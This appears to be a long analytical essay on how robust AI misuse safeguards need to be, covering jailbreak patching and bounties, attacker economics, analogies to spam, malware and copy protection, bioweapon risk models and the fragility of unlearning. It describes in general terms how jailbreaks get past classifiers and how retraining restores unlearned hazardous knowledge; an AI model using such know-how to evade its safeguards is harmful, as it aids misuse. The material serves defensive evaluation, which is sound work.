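In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and compared which harmful requests got through. Excluding the strongest safeguard, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards had a similar correlation of 0.62. Most of the correlation between safeguards was explained by some requests being easier to get answered than others.

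The number of layers was also a poor guide to how much protection they gave. One classifier cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to compare, the complete system let through more attacks than expected from testing the layers separately. The models were small and old, so the percentages may not apply to today's systems, but the advice to test the layers together still applies.

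Using monitors from different companies is unlikely to make their failures independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a newer preprint on code written by twelve AI models. Combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

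### Patches and bounties

Defenders can respond to shared jailbreaks by quickly blocking them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks, then trained an input classifier on them. This cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of new variants by 93.6%. They set the classifier's threshold so that it would not refuse more harmless requests than before.

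Without the extra generated attacks, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used the full set. But the researchers had prepared the new variants in advance, so the test did not include an attacker who studied the patch and designed a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might learn to exploit the patching method itself.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is a more realistic case, though it concerned only one technique. In over 99% of cases, the new classifier blocked the jailbreak that Amazon had reported, but it also produced more false positives. The company announced the fix 18 days after the government's order, and most customers had no access to the model in the meantime. Anthropic concedes that jailbreaks are harder to find and patch than ordinary software flaws.

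Fast patching can multiply an attacker's costs. An attacker with a 60-day project needs only one $10,000 jailbreak if it works throughout, but needs twelve, at a total of $120,000, if each is patched after five days. This assumes that the developer discovers every jailbreak and that each new one costs as much as the last. A small variation on the old method may be much cheaper, and the developer may never discover a jailbreak that is used sparingly.

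A slow response can be fast enough if the harm takes months to prepare. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would have been in time. Clymer and colleagues say the method doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

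The main reason to pay for jailbreak reports is that a developer can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and later raised the maximum to $25,000. Its standing programme also gives people a legitimate way to report jailbreaks that are already public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a separate contest with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, but only one passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

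A bounty for jailbreaks doesn't have to match the highest criminal offer, since many finders would rather be paid legally. However, a dishonest finder can take the reward and still sell the jailbreak, and an intelligence service has no reason to report what it finds. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case goes further and buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. This would keep some jailbreaks away from novices, but it would also give people another reason to produce them.

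Monitoring helps with jailbreaks that nobody reports. Redwood Research suggests an automated system that reads jailbreak forums, tests the latest methods and, once a human approves, trains the classifiers to block them. The developer could also search recent conversations for signs of the same method, which might identify people who had already used it. The system would need protection against people who post false examples to corrupt the training.

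### Which attackers higher costs deter

Making attacks more expensive or difficult works best against people with little money, skill or patience. It stops most casual users, and it can stop a novice who wants to build a weapon if no cheap universal jailbreak is in circulation. The threat of prosecution also matters more to someone who has to use a real name.

Criminals who work for profit will compare the cost of getting past safeguards with what they expect to earn. Greenblatt and Shlegeris point out that thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than they are helps mainly by making their work cheaper. If getting past the safeguards costs more than hiring a hacker, the criminal gains little from the model. A safeguard can therefore be useful against cybercrime even if it lets many requests through. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that keeping damage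 below $100 million might require stopping misuse only after the first 100,000 queries, whereas in biology a few hundred could be too many. But an attacker who expects to earn millions from one ransomware attack may be willing to pay $10,000, or even $500,000, to get past the safeguards.

Costs of this size will not deter a government or a wealthy terrorist group. Such attackers can pay specialists, obtain many identities and keep a jailbreak secret until they need it. Those that already employ experts would gain less from the model, but a group with money and no scientists could gain a great deal. Against that group, the developer has to rely on detecting the attack in time or on barriers outside the model, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work.

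## What do spam, malware, copy protection and fraud show?

Email providers, antivirus companies, game publishers and banks have spent decades defending against attackers they cannot fully stop. Email and bank cards remain useful even though spam and fraud continue. Copy protection has done worse, because once one person cracks a game, anyone can download the pirated copy. The reasons for this difference help predict which kinds of AI misuse an imperfect safeguard can contain.

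### Malware

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no detector can correctly sort every program into viruses and non-viruses by examining its code. Suppose somebody has built a perfect detector, D. A virus writer can then write a program, CV, that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

if D(CV) = "virus", infect nothing

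if D(CV) = "not a virus", infect other programs

Suppose a program, CV, checks itself with a virus detector, D, and then does the opposite of what the result implies. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies CV as harmless, CV infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no virus detector can be perfect.

This theorem, like some of those about language models, leaves room for a very good detector. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, points out that the proof relies on one specially constructed program, and that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. In practice, antivirus companies accept some missed viruses to keep false positives low enough not to annoy customers.

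Cohen showed that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, but that a virus writer can get past any particular detector. For instance, a detector can catch his example virus by looking for the number 1234567 in a program's first line, but the writer can evade it by changing the number to 123456. He also described a virus that adds random statements each time it copies itself, so that its copies look different.

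Antivirus products are useful against viruses that spread widely because the antivirus company is likely to get a copy, and it needs only one to write a rule that protects all its customers. Suppose a new virus would infect 1,000 computers a day for 100 days. If the product misses it at first but an update stops it after five days, the total falls from 100,000 infections to 5,000. This works much less well against a virus written for a single victim, because the company may never see a copy.

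A defender can also watch what a program does when it runs. Evans describes software that redirects a suspicious program's changes to temporary copies of the user's files, and he sees no theoretical reason why behaviour monitors could not be perfect. But it is hard to define malicious behaviour without blocking useful programs, because the same action can be legitimate or harmful, as with the security tester and the burglar. Cohen thought this difficulty was fundamental. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, can produce a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by his definition.

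As a practical measure, he suggested tolerating some errors and flagging behaviour that is rare in normal use. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but the virus then spreads more slowly. Account monitoring similarly delays an AI model's user who spreads suspicious questions over many months to avoid a ban.

Cohen also warned that if everyone used the same defence, a single virus might defeat it everywhere. A hosted AI model is close to this situation because one universal jailbreak may work from any account, but one patch also protects the whole service at once.

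### Spam

Spammers need many successes because each sale earns them little. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how rarely they succeed. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. They then counted the people who tried to buy something. The table shows the results for 26 days of pharmacy advertising.

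| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The pharmacy spam campaign produced one purchase for every 12.4 million addresses. Filters were one reason the rate was so low. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo let in about one in 58,000, and Hotmail let in none. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, set slightly more permissively than usual, let in about one in 760. Kanich and colleagues caution that these figures come from a single campaign over a short period.

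A spam campaign makes money only if

purchases per message × profit per purchase > cost of sending a message

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. If the pharmacy took half, the spammer earned $3.93 per million. Hiring someone to send the messages cost almost $80 per million, so a spammer who did so would have lost about $76 per million. Storm kept advertising the pharmacy anyway. Kanich and colleagues suggest that its operators were selling the drugs themselves and paid nobody to send the messages. They estimate that the campaign could have brought in about $3.5 million a year across the whole network.

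Filters did not end spam, but they may have cut profits so far that only operators who ran the whole business themselves could make money. They were less effective against spam that didn't require recipients to spend money. When Storm sent fake electronic postcards that installed its software, about one address in 265,000 led to an infection, nearly fifty times the rate of pharmacy purchases.

Other researchers looked for a weak point in the business behind spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced nearly a billion links from spam to the businesses behind them and made more than 100 purchases. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

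Banks were also much harder to replace than the spammers' other suppliers. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies could host a website. But few banks would knowingly take such customers, and the researchers could find no payment company that would open an account for this kind of business in less than five days. The researchers kept buying from the main sellers for another four months and saw only one new bank.

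Brand owners and card networks soon tested this finding. As Krebs on Security (2012) describes, companies whose trademarks the sellers had infringed complained to Visa. Visa's standard process is to warn the seller's bank that it could be fined, and the bank then investigates. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and found that a focused campaign had devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful campaigns against online pharmacies closed some programmes and pushed others towards riskier ways of taking payment, while the survivors developed countermeasures.

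This approach works only against spam that sells something. The banks could do nothing about Storm's postcards, for example. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) rejected reports that closing the banks would end spam, since much of it does not sell goods directly and spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Still, the defenders achieved a good deal by going after the supplier that was hardest to replace, without getting better at recognising spam. Hard-to-replace accounts have a similar effect in the earlier cost model for jailbreaks.

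### Copy protection

Copy protection is meant to stop people from using or sharing a film, song or game they have not paid for. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, explains why it keeps failing. The paper uses "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied discs.

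The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) summarises their argument in three steps. Nobody can stop people who want to share files. Once they share files, one unprotected copy is enough to supply everyone. No copy protection is likely to be strong enough to prevent that one copy. The blog calls this "break once, infringe anywhere".

The numbers favour the attackers even if the protection is very good. Suppose 100,000 people buy a game and each has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking its protection. The chance that at least one succeeds is

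1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

If the protection were a hundred times stronger, so that each buyer had a one in a million chance of breaking it, the figure would still be almost 10%. The publisher usually can't watch these attempts, because they happen on buyers' own computers. It also can't recall an unprotected copy afterwards.

Publishers still pay for copy protection because delaying piracy is valuable. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied Denuvo, a commercial protection system for PC games, using a sample of 86 games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a game lost about 20% of its revenue if someone broke its protection in the first week, but only 5% if this happened after six weeks.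 For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million, having its protection broken after six weeks instead of in the first week would therefore save about $1.5 million.

Slashdot reports the average loss as 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks. Volckmann had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts. Crackers may also choose the most popular games first, which would make the effect of piracy harder to isolate.

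After twelve weeks, the games earned so little that piracy made almost no difference. Volckmann concludes that publishers could then remove Denuvo with little loss of revenue, and might win over customers who dislike it. One reason to dislike it, according to HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money*, is that it often makes games run worse for the people who paid for them.

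### Payment fraud

Banks can tolerate some fraud because they see every card payment and can reverse many of the fraudulent ones. According to McCoy and colleagues, the bank that issued the card often decides immediately whether to approve an online payment. It can consider the amount, the type of business and the country of the seller's bank. For a fee, the seller can also check whether the customer's address matches the one on file.

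If a fraudulent payment gets through, the customer can dispute it, sometimes many months later. The card networks make the seller's bank liable for the refund, known as a chargeback. The bank normally recovers the money from the seller, but if the seller has disappeared, the bank pays.

This rule gives the seller's bank a strong reason to prevent fraud, so the bank investigates businesses before accepting them and charges more to those it considers risky. A low-risk shop may pay less than 2% of its sales in fees, while a high-risk online seller may pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days.

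Suppose such a seller takes in $100,000 a month and the bank holds back 10% for six months. After six months, the bank has $60,000 in reserve. If the seller then vanishes and customers reclaim $50,000, the reserve covers it. If they reclaim $90,000, the bank loses $30,000, the kind of loss a bank can budget for.

Sellers also pay for chargebacks, so they check for fraud themselves. They compare the location of the customer's internet connection with the card's address and the delivery address. Even sellers of counterfeit software do this, because a customer with a stolen card would cost them money and could put their bank account at risk.

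Criminals get around these controls as well. Some set up networks of shell companies to process payments for other businesses. McCoy and colleagues also cite a study of fake antivirus sellers, who adjusted their refunds to keep disputes below the level that would alert the bank. The system does not need to catch all of them. If an extra check would prevent $1 million of fraud but turn away honest customers worth $3 million in profit, a bank will usually accept the fraud.

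### How the cases compare with AI misuse

The table compares the four cases with three kinds of AI misuse, assuming that the attacker uses a hosted model.

| Case | Is one success enough? | Does the defender see attempts? | Can it patch centrally? | Is the harm bounded and reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | For a targeted attack, yes | Partly, once copies spread | Mostly, through updates | Usually bounded, but stolen data stays stolen |
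| Spam | No, it takes millions of messages | Yes | Yes, at the mail provider | Mostly both |
| Copy protection | Yes, one copy can supply everyone | Rarely | Only for copies not yet broken | Bounded by lost sales, but not reversible |
| Payment fraud | No, each theft takes another success | Yes, every payment | Yes, at banks and card networks | Mostly both |
| Fraud with AI | No | Partly: the developer sees requests and banks see payments | Yes, for the model | Bounded for each victim, sometimes reversible |
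| Cyber misuse | Sometimes | Partly: the developer sees requests but not the attack itself | Yes for the model, but owners must fix their own software | Usually bounded, less so for hospitals or power grids |
| Biological misuse | Possibly, if the pathogen spreads | Partly: the developer sees requests but not laboratory work | Yes for the model, but not for instructions already given | Neither, in the worst case |

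Fraud with AI most resembles spam and payment fraud, because a criminal needs many victims and banks can still stop some of the payments after the model has written a convincing message. But AI could change the economics that limited spam. At the 2008 prices, a spammer who hired someone to send messages would have broken even if the messages had persuaded about twenty times as many people to buy. Scam victims may also send the money willingly by bank transfer, which can be harder to reverse than a card payment. And an AI developer may have less reason to prevent fraud than a seller's bank does, because the bank pays for chargebacks while the developer doesn't automatically pay for scams its model helped to write.

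For cyber misuse, malware is the better comparison, because defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it. The developer of a hosted model has an advantage over an antivirus company, because anyone testing a jailbreak on the real model has to send the attempts to the developer, while a virus writer can buy the antivirus product and test new viruses against it in private. However, the developer may never learn what an attacker did with the code the model wrote, whereas an antivirus company can study copies of a virus from infected computers.

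Denuvo's record also suggests that a delay can be valuable in cybersecurity. If a safeguard keeps attackers from finding a software flaw for six weeks and the software's owner fixes the flaw in five, the safeguard has worked even if someone breaks it in the seventh. The delay helps only if the owner learns of the flaw and customers install the fix.

Biological misuse shares the worst feature of copy protection, which is that a single successful attacker could be enough to cause the harm. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a cracked game is ready to play, whereas someone with instructions for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The developer of a hosted model can also see people trying to get the instructions, while a game publisher usually can't see people trying to crack its game.

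The comparison is too optimistic in other respects. Most of a game's revenue comes in its first twelve weeks, but instructions for a pathogen can remain dangerous for years, so a short delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare. A publisher also knows roughly how much it can lose, and a bank can set aside money to cover thousands of frauds, but the harm from a pandemic could not be undone with money.

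The campaign against the spammers' banks may be a more useful precedent for biology than any of the filters. It worked best where sellers depended on a service that few suppliers would provide and that took time to replace. If a step in making a biological weapon depends on a similar service, controlling that service could stop an attacker who has already got past the model's safeguards.

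## How robust is robust enough to prevent a catastrophe?

A bank can decide how much fraud to accept because it knows roughly how many frauds to expect and what each will cost. The equivalent calculation for AI misuse takes the earlier formula for the number of extra harms and multiplies it by D, the damage from one success in money or lives:

expected extra harm per year = N × q × u × D

As before, N is the number of people who seriously try, q is each person's chance of getting past the safeguards, and u is the uplift. Safeguards mainly reduce q. Measures outside the model, such as better vaccines or faster software repairs, can reduce D.

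### Harms that add up and harms that need happen only once

Suppose 10,000 people a year try to use a model for fraud, and its help would let each of them steal an extra $5,000 on average (u × D). Without safeguards, the extra loss is $50 million a year. If safeguards stop 99% of these people, the loss falls to $500,000. Further improvements reduce the loss in proportion to the number of people who still get through, and the developer can stop once the harm to honest users from blocking more fraud would outweigh the savings.

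With an engineered pandemic, the first success is already a catastrophe. If 100 people try independently and the safeguards stop each of them with a probability of 99%, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

So a block rate that prevents almost all the fraud would let a would-be bioterrorist through in most years.

But an attacker who gets past the safeguards has only gained the model's help. The table shows how much the risk of a catastrophe depends on what 100 such attackers could do with that help.

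| Uplift for an attacker who gets through | Yearly chance of an extra catastrophe at a 99% block rate | Block rate needed to cut that chance to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 percentage point | 1% | 99.99% |
| 10 percentage points | 9.5% | 99.999% |
| 50 percentage points | 39% | 99.9998% |

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. If the catastrophe killed ten million people, that limit would still allow 1,000 expected deaths a year.

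The 63% figure also depends on attackers failing for unrelated reasons. If all 100 instead relied on the same jailbreak, which had a 1% chance of working, the chance that anybody got through would be only 1%, but if one person did, they all would. The average fraud loss would stay the same, but bad years would be rarer and much worse. For a pandemic, where one success is enough, the shared jailbreak would be no more dangerous than separate ones, and less dangerous if the uplift is large. But sharing a jailbreak usually raises q.

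Nobody knows N for biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted misuse in seven areas, including fraud, cyber operations and biology. It selected the most notable cases and did not publish a full count, so we know that people attempt misuse but not how many do.

### From red-team hours to expected deaths

Clymer and colleagues turn this kind of formula into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can sometimes argue that its model is unable to help with a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that once the model can help, the argument has to account for safeguards. Clymer and colleagues work through such an argument for an imaginary developer.

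The developer first sets a limit on expected harm per year, such as a number of deaths. Specialists then write harmful requests that represent the likely route to a weapon. A red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as a model without safeguards).

The testers should be better at getting past the safeguards than real novices. They can choose the order of the requests and buy jailbreaks on the black market. They earn bonuses for success and hold no shares in the developer. The developer doesn't train its filters on the testers' attacks, except through the routine patching that ordinary attackers would also face. Otherwise the filters might learn to stop only these testers.

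The developer combines the testers' recorded times, including the penalty for bans, and extends the results to attackers who persist longer than the testers did.

Experts estimate the other inputs. These are the number of attempts a year, the damage from each success, how long attackers persist, and their chance of success after a given time, both with no AI and with an unguarded model. The red team's results then show how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. In each case,

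risk = a × D × (average of p(t) over all attackers)

where a is the number of attempts and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time t. The model's contribution is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no AI. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no AI uses the success curve for the unguarded model, which looks like a slip.)

Here is an invented example in which safeguards make everything take three times as long.

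| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 0.86% | 0.18% |

With 20 attempts a year, the unguarded model would cause about one extra success every seven years (20 × 0.73%). The guarded model would cause one every 100 years (20 × 0.05%), so the safeguards remove 93% of the added risk. But if each success kills a million people, the guarded model still adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. All of the remaining risk comes from the attackers who persist for a year, and a few weeks of red-teaming reveals least about them.

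Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, they assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that attempts are independent. A widely reported jailbreak could undermine both assumptions by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried. They also assume that attackers ask a guarded model the same questions they would ask an unguarded one. A sensible attacker would look up whatever they could elsewhere and ask the guarded model risky questions only about what they couldn't find.

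The experts' estimates are probably the weakest part. Nobody can measure how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, or how likely a novice is to succeed after six months, the way a red team can measure hours. If there were 200 attempts instead of 20, the expected deaths in the example would rise tenfold, and red-teaming would not reveal the mistake. Choosing cautious values can also mislead, because the errors multiply. A developer that doubles each of four inputs to be safe gets an estimate sixteen times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious evaluations would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

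The safety case also covers only novices, so the developer has to show that the model does not add too much risk by helping other people. That would be difficult for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that without safeguards this model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Finally, the safeguards have to stay switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors needed no jailbreak during that time, and even a perfect result in a red-team test of the filters would not have revealed the problem. The added risk may have been small, because the contractors were presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public.

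### What a laboratory trial found

The uplift is easier to study than the number of attackers, because researchers can give some people a model and compare them with people who don't have one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

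The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%).

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with the models also succeeded about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible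 interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest loss, no effect or more than a doubling.

The main result is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people finished the core sequence. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish it. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

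That uncertainty greatly affects the risk estimate. Suppose a novice without AI has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and 100 novices a year try with an unguarded model. The model would cause one extra catastrophe about every 25 years if it multiplied their chance by 1.4, or about every six years if it multiplied it by 2.62. We can't determine from the trial which multiplier is closer to the truth, or what the starting chance is. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so their success rates are weak evidence of how many novices could make a real weapon.

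The uplift from today's models could be larger. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more were no better at growing cells, and participants with and without access both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

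### What developers report about newer models

For the models released since then, much of the public evidence consists of developers' own judgements. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it released Fable 5, and its explanation cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. The model could speed up such programmes, so the company is concerned about them as well as about novices.

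Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any models it has released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave preliminary evidence in August that Astra might reach "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in the company's safety framework. OpenAI confirmed the classification in September.

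All these assessments are self-reported. A company has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is, but it has reason to advertise how capable it is, and danger and capability are hard to separate here. The assessments also don't give a value for u. A model can do very well on written biology tests and still be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues found.

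### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set out what each company must do when a model becomes this capable. The table compares their requirements.

| Capability threshold | What the safeguards should achieve |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
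| Anthropic, novel weapons: the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | The same for well-resourced groups, which should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
| OpenAI, High | The risks are "sufficiently minimized" before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The risks are also sufficiently minimised during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |

Neither standard gives a number, such as a minimum block rate, a maximum probability of catastrophe or a limit on expected deaths. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls OpenAI's standard "super vague" and points out that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right goal at any level of danger.

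Anthropic's wording is a little more precise, because it limits how much the model may increase one attacker's chance of success, which is roughly q × u. But it does not account for the number of attackers. Though an increase of 0.01 percentage points would seem insignificant for one attacker, the same increase for each of 100 attackers adds a 1% chance of catastrophe every year.

Anthropic is also more specific about methods. It plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers and to combine them with bug bounties, monitoring and special access for trusted users. This gives outsiders a baseline for judging new safeguards, but the baseline is a system from 2025, when Anthropic expected attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A newer model that can do more of the work in one session might leave the developer much less time to catch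 an attacker, even if its filters are just as good.

The strong-argument standard is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for known weapons but says it can't guarantee that it will against attackers who keep adapting. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment because it feared that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development.

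The frameworks also cover different harms. Anthropic's table of thresholds has none for cyber misuse, although the company uses classifiers to block it. OpenAI's framework includes cybersecurity, so Astra's classification led to tighter controls.

Anthropic (2026) says that the Risk Reports it publishes under its policy "quantify risk", but it gives its overall ratings in words. In its September assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, as opposed to misuse, as low rather than very low. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer has to translate such labels into numbers before it can start its safety case, because otherwise nobody can check whether the estimated risk is below the limit.

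### Can anyone estimate such a rare risk?

A sceptic can reply that any such number would be made up. We have no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, and the inputs are so uncertain that their product is not very informative. Suppose the number of attackers is between 10 and 1,000, the chance of getting past the safeguards is between 0.1% and 10%, and the uplift is between 0.01 and 1 percentage points. The result then ranges from one catastrophe in a million years to one every year.

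However, a developer relies on an estimate whether it releases the model or holds it back, even if it never writes that estimate down. If it releases the model, it must act as if the answer is near the low end of this range. If it holds the model back, it denies vaccine researchers the model's help on the grounds that the risk is too high.

Suppose a developer will accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. It expects 100 attackers a year, and it thinks the model would raise each one's chance of causing a catastrophe by one percentage point. Then the safeguards can let through no more than one attacker in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, about 30,000 independent attackers would have to try and fail. Anthropic's first bounty programme had about 183 active participants. Even if every attacker failed in a test of that size, the result could not justify the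 release by itself. The developer would also need good reasons to think that attackers are few, that the model helps them very little, or that something else would stop them.

Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain risk model is generally better than none. Their view is most convincing when a developer is comparing safeguards, because halving q halves the expected harm whatever the values of N, u and D. It is less convincing when a developer is deciding whether to release an AI model, because that decision depends on the total expected harm, and the estimate of that total could be wrong by a factor of thousands. A developer should therefore publish the range of estimates and the assumptions behind it, rather than a single figure.

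Independent reviewers could then challenge those assumptions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Even with access to additional non-public material, METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Misuse estimates need at least as much scrutiny, since they also depend on guesses about how many people will try to misuse a model.

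## Is removing a capability better than refusing to use it?

Refusal training and filters lower an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards (q), while capability removal lowers the uplift an attacker gains by doing so (u). A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never acquired. Removal would also ease the demands on every other safeguard. If it cut the uplift to a tenth, about ten times as many attackers could get through at the same overall risk.

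Suppose the library wants a chatbot that doesn't know how its detective novels end. With unlearning, the library trains the chatbot on whole novels and then trains it further until it stops producing the endings. With data filtering, the library cuts out the last chapters before training. With localisation, it trains the chatbot on whole novels in a way that stores the endings in one part of the network, and then deletes that part.

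### Unlearning a finished model

To measure how well a capability has been removed, researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. The questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and test knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, such as which viruses can carry genes into cells that aren't dividing. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

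Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which later work uses as a standard of comparison. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explain how it works. The developer collects some text on the dangerous topic and some on harmless topics, and picks a random vector r that has no meaning. Further training then adjusts the model's weights to minimise, in simplified form,

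‖a(dangerous text) − r‖² + λ‖a(harmless text) − a₀(harmless text)‖²

where a stands for the model's internal activations, a₀ for the activations it had before unlearning, and λ (lambda) for the importance of leaving harmless topics alone. On dangerous text, the activations move towards noise, so the rest of the network has nothing useful to work with. On harmless text, they stay close to what they were.

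### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

Unlearned models often score close to 25% on WMDP, which is chance level, but they may still contain the knowledge being tested. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that cut a model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting its activations as it ran. The method changed none of the model's weights, so everything the model had learned was still stored in them. *REBEL* (2026) reports that hostile prompts could still extract biology knowledge from unlearned models that scored near chance on that subject.

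Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a stricter test. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from those. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. It is as if the library retrained its chatbot on the endings of ten novels, and the chatbot could then give the endings of ninety more. Those endings must still have been stored in the chatbot, because it couldn't have learned them from the ten.

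Łucki and colleagues similarly concluded in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that unlearning is about as fragile as refusal training, because both mainly hide knowledge. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), retraining an RMU-treated model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities.

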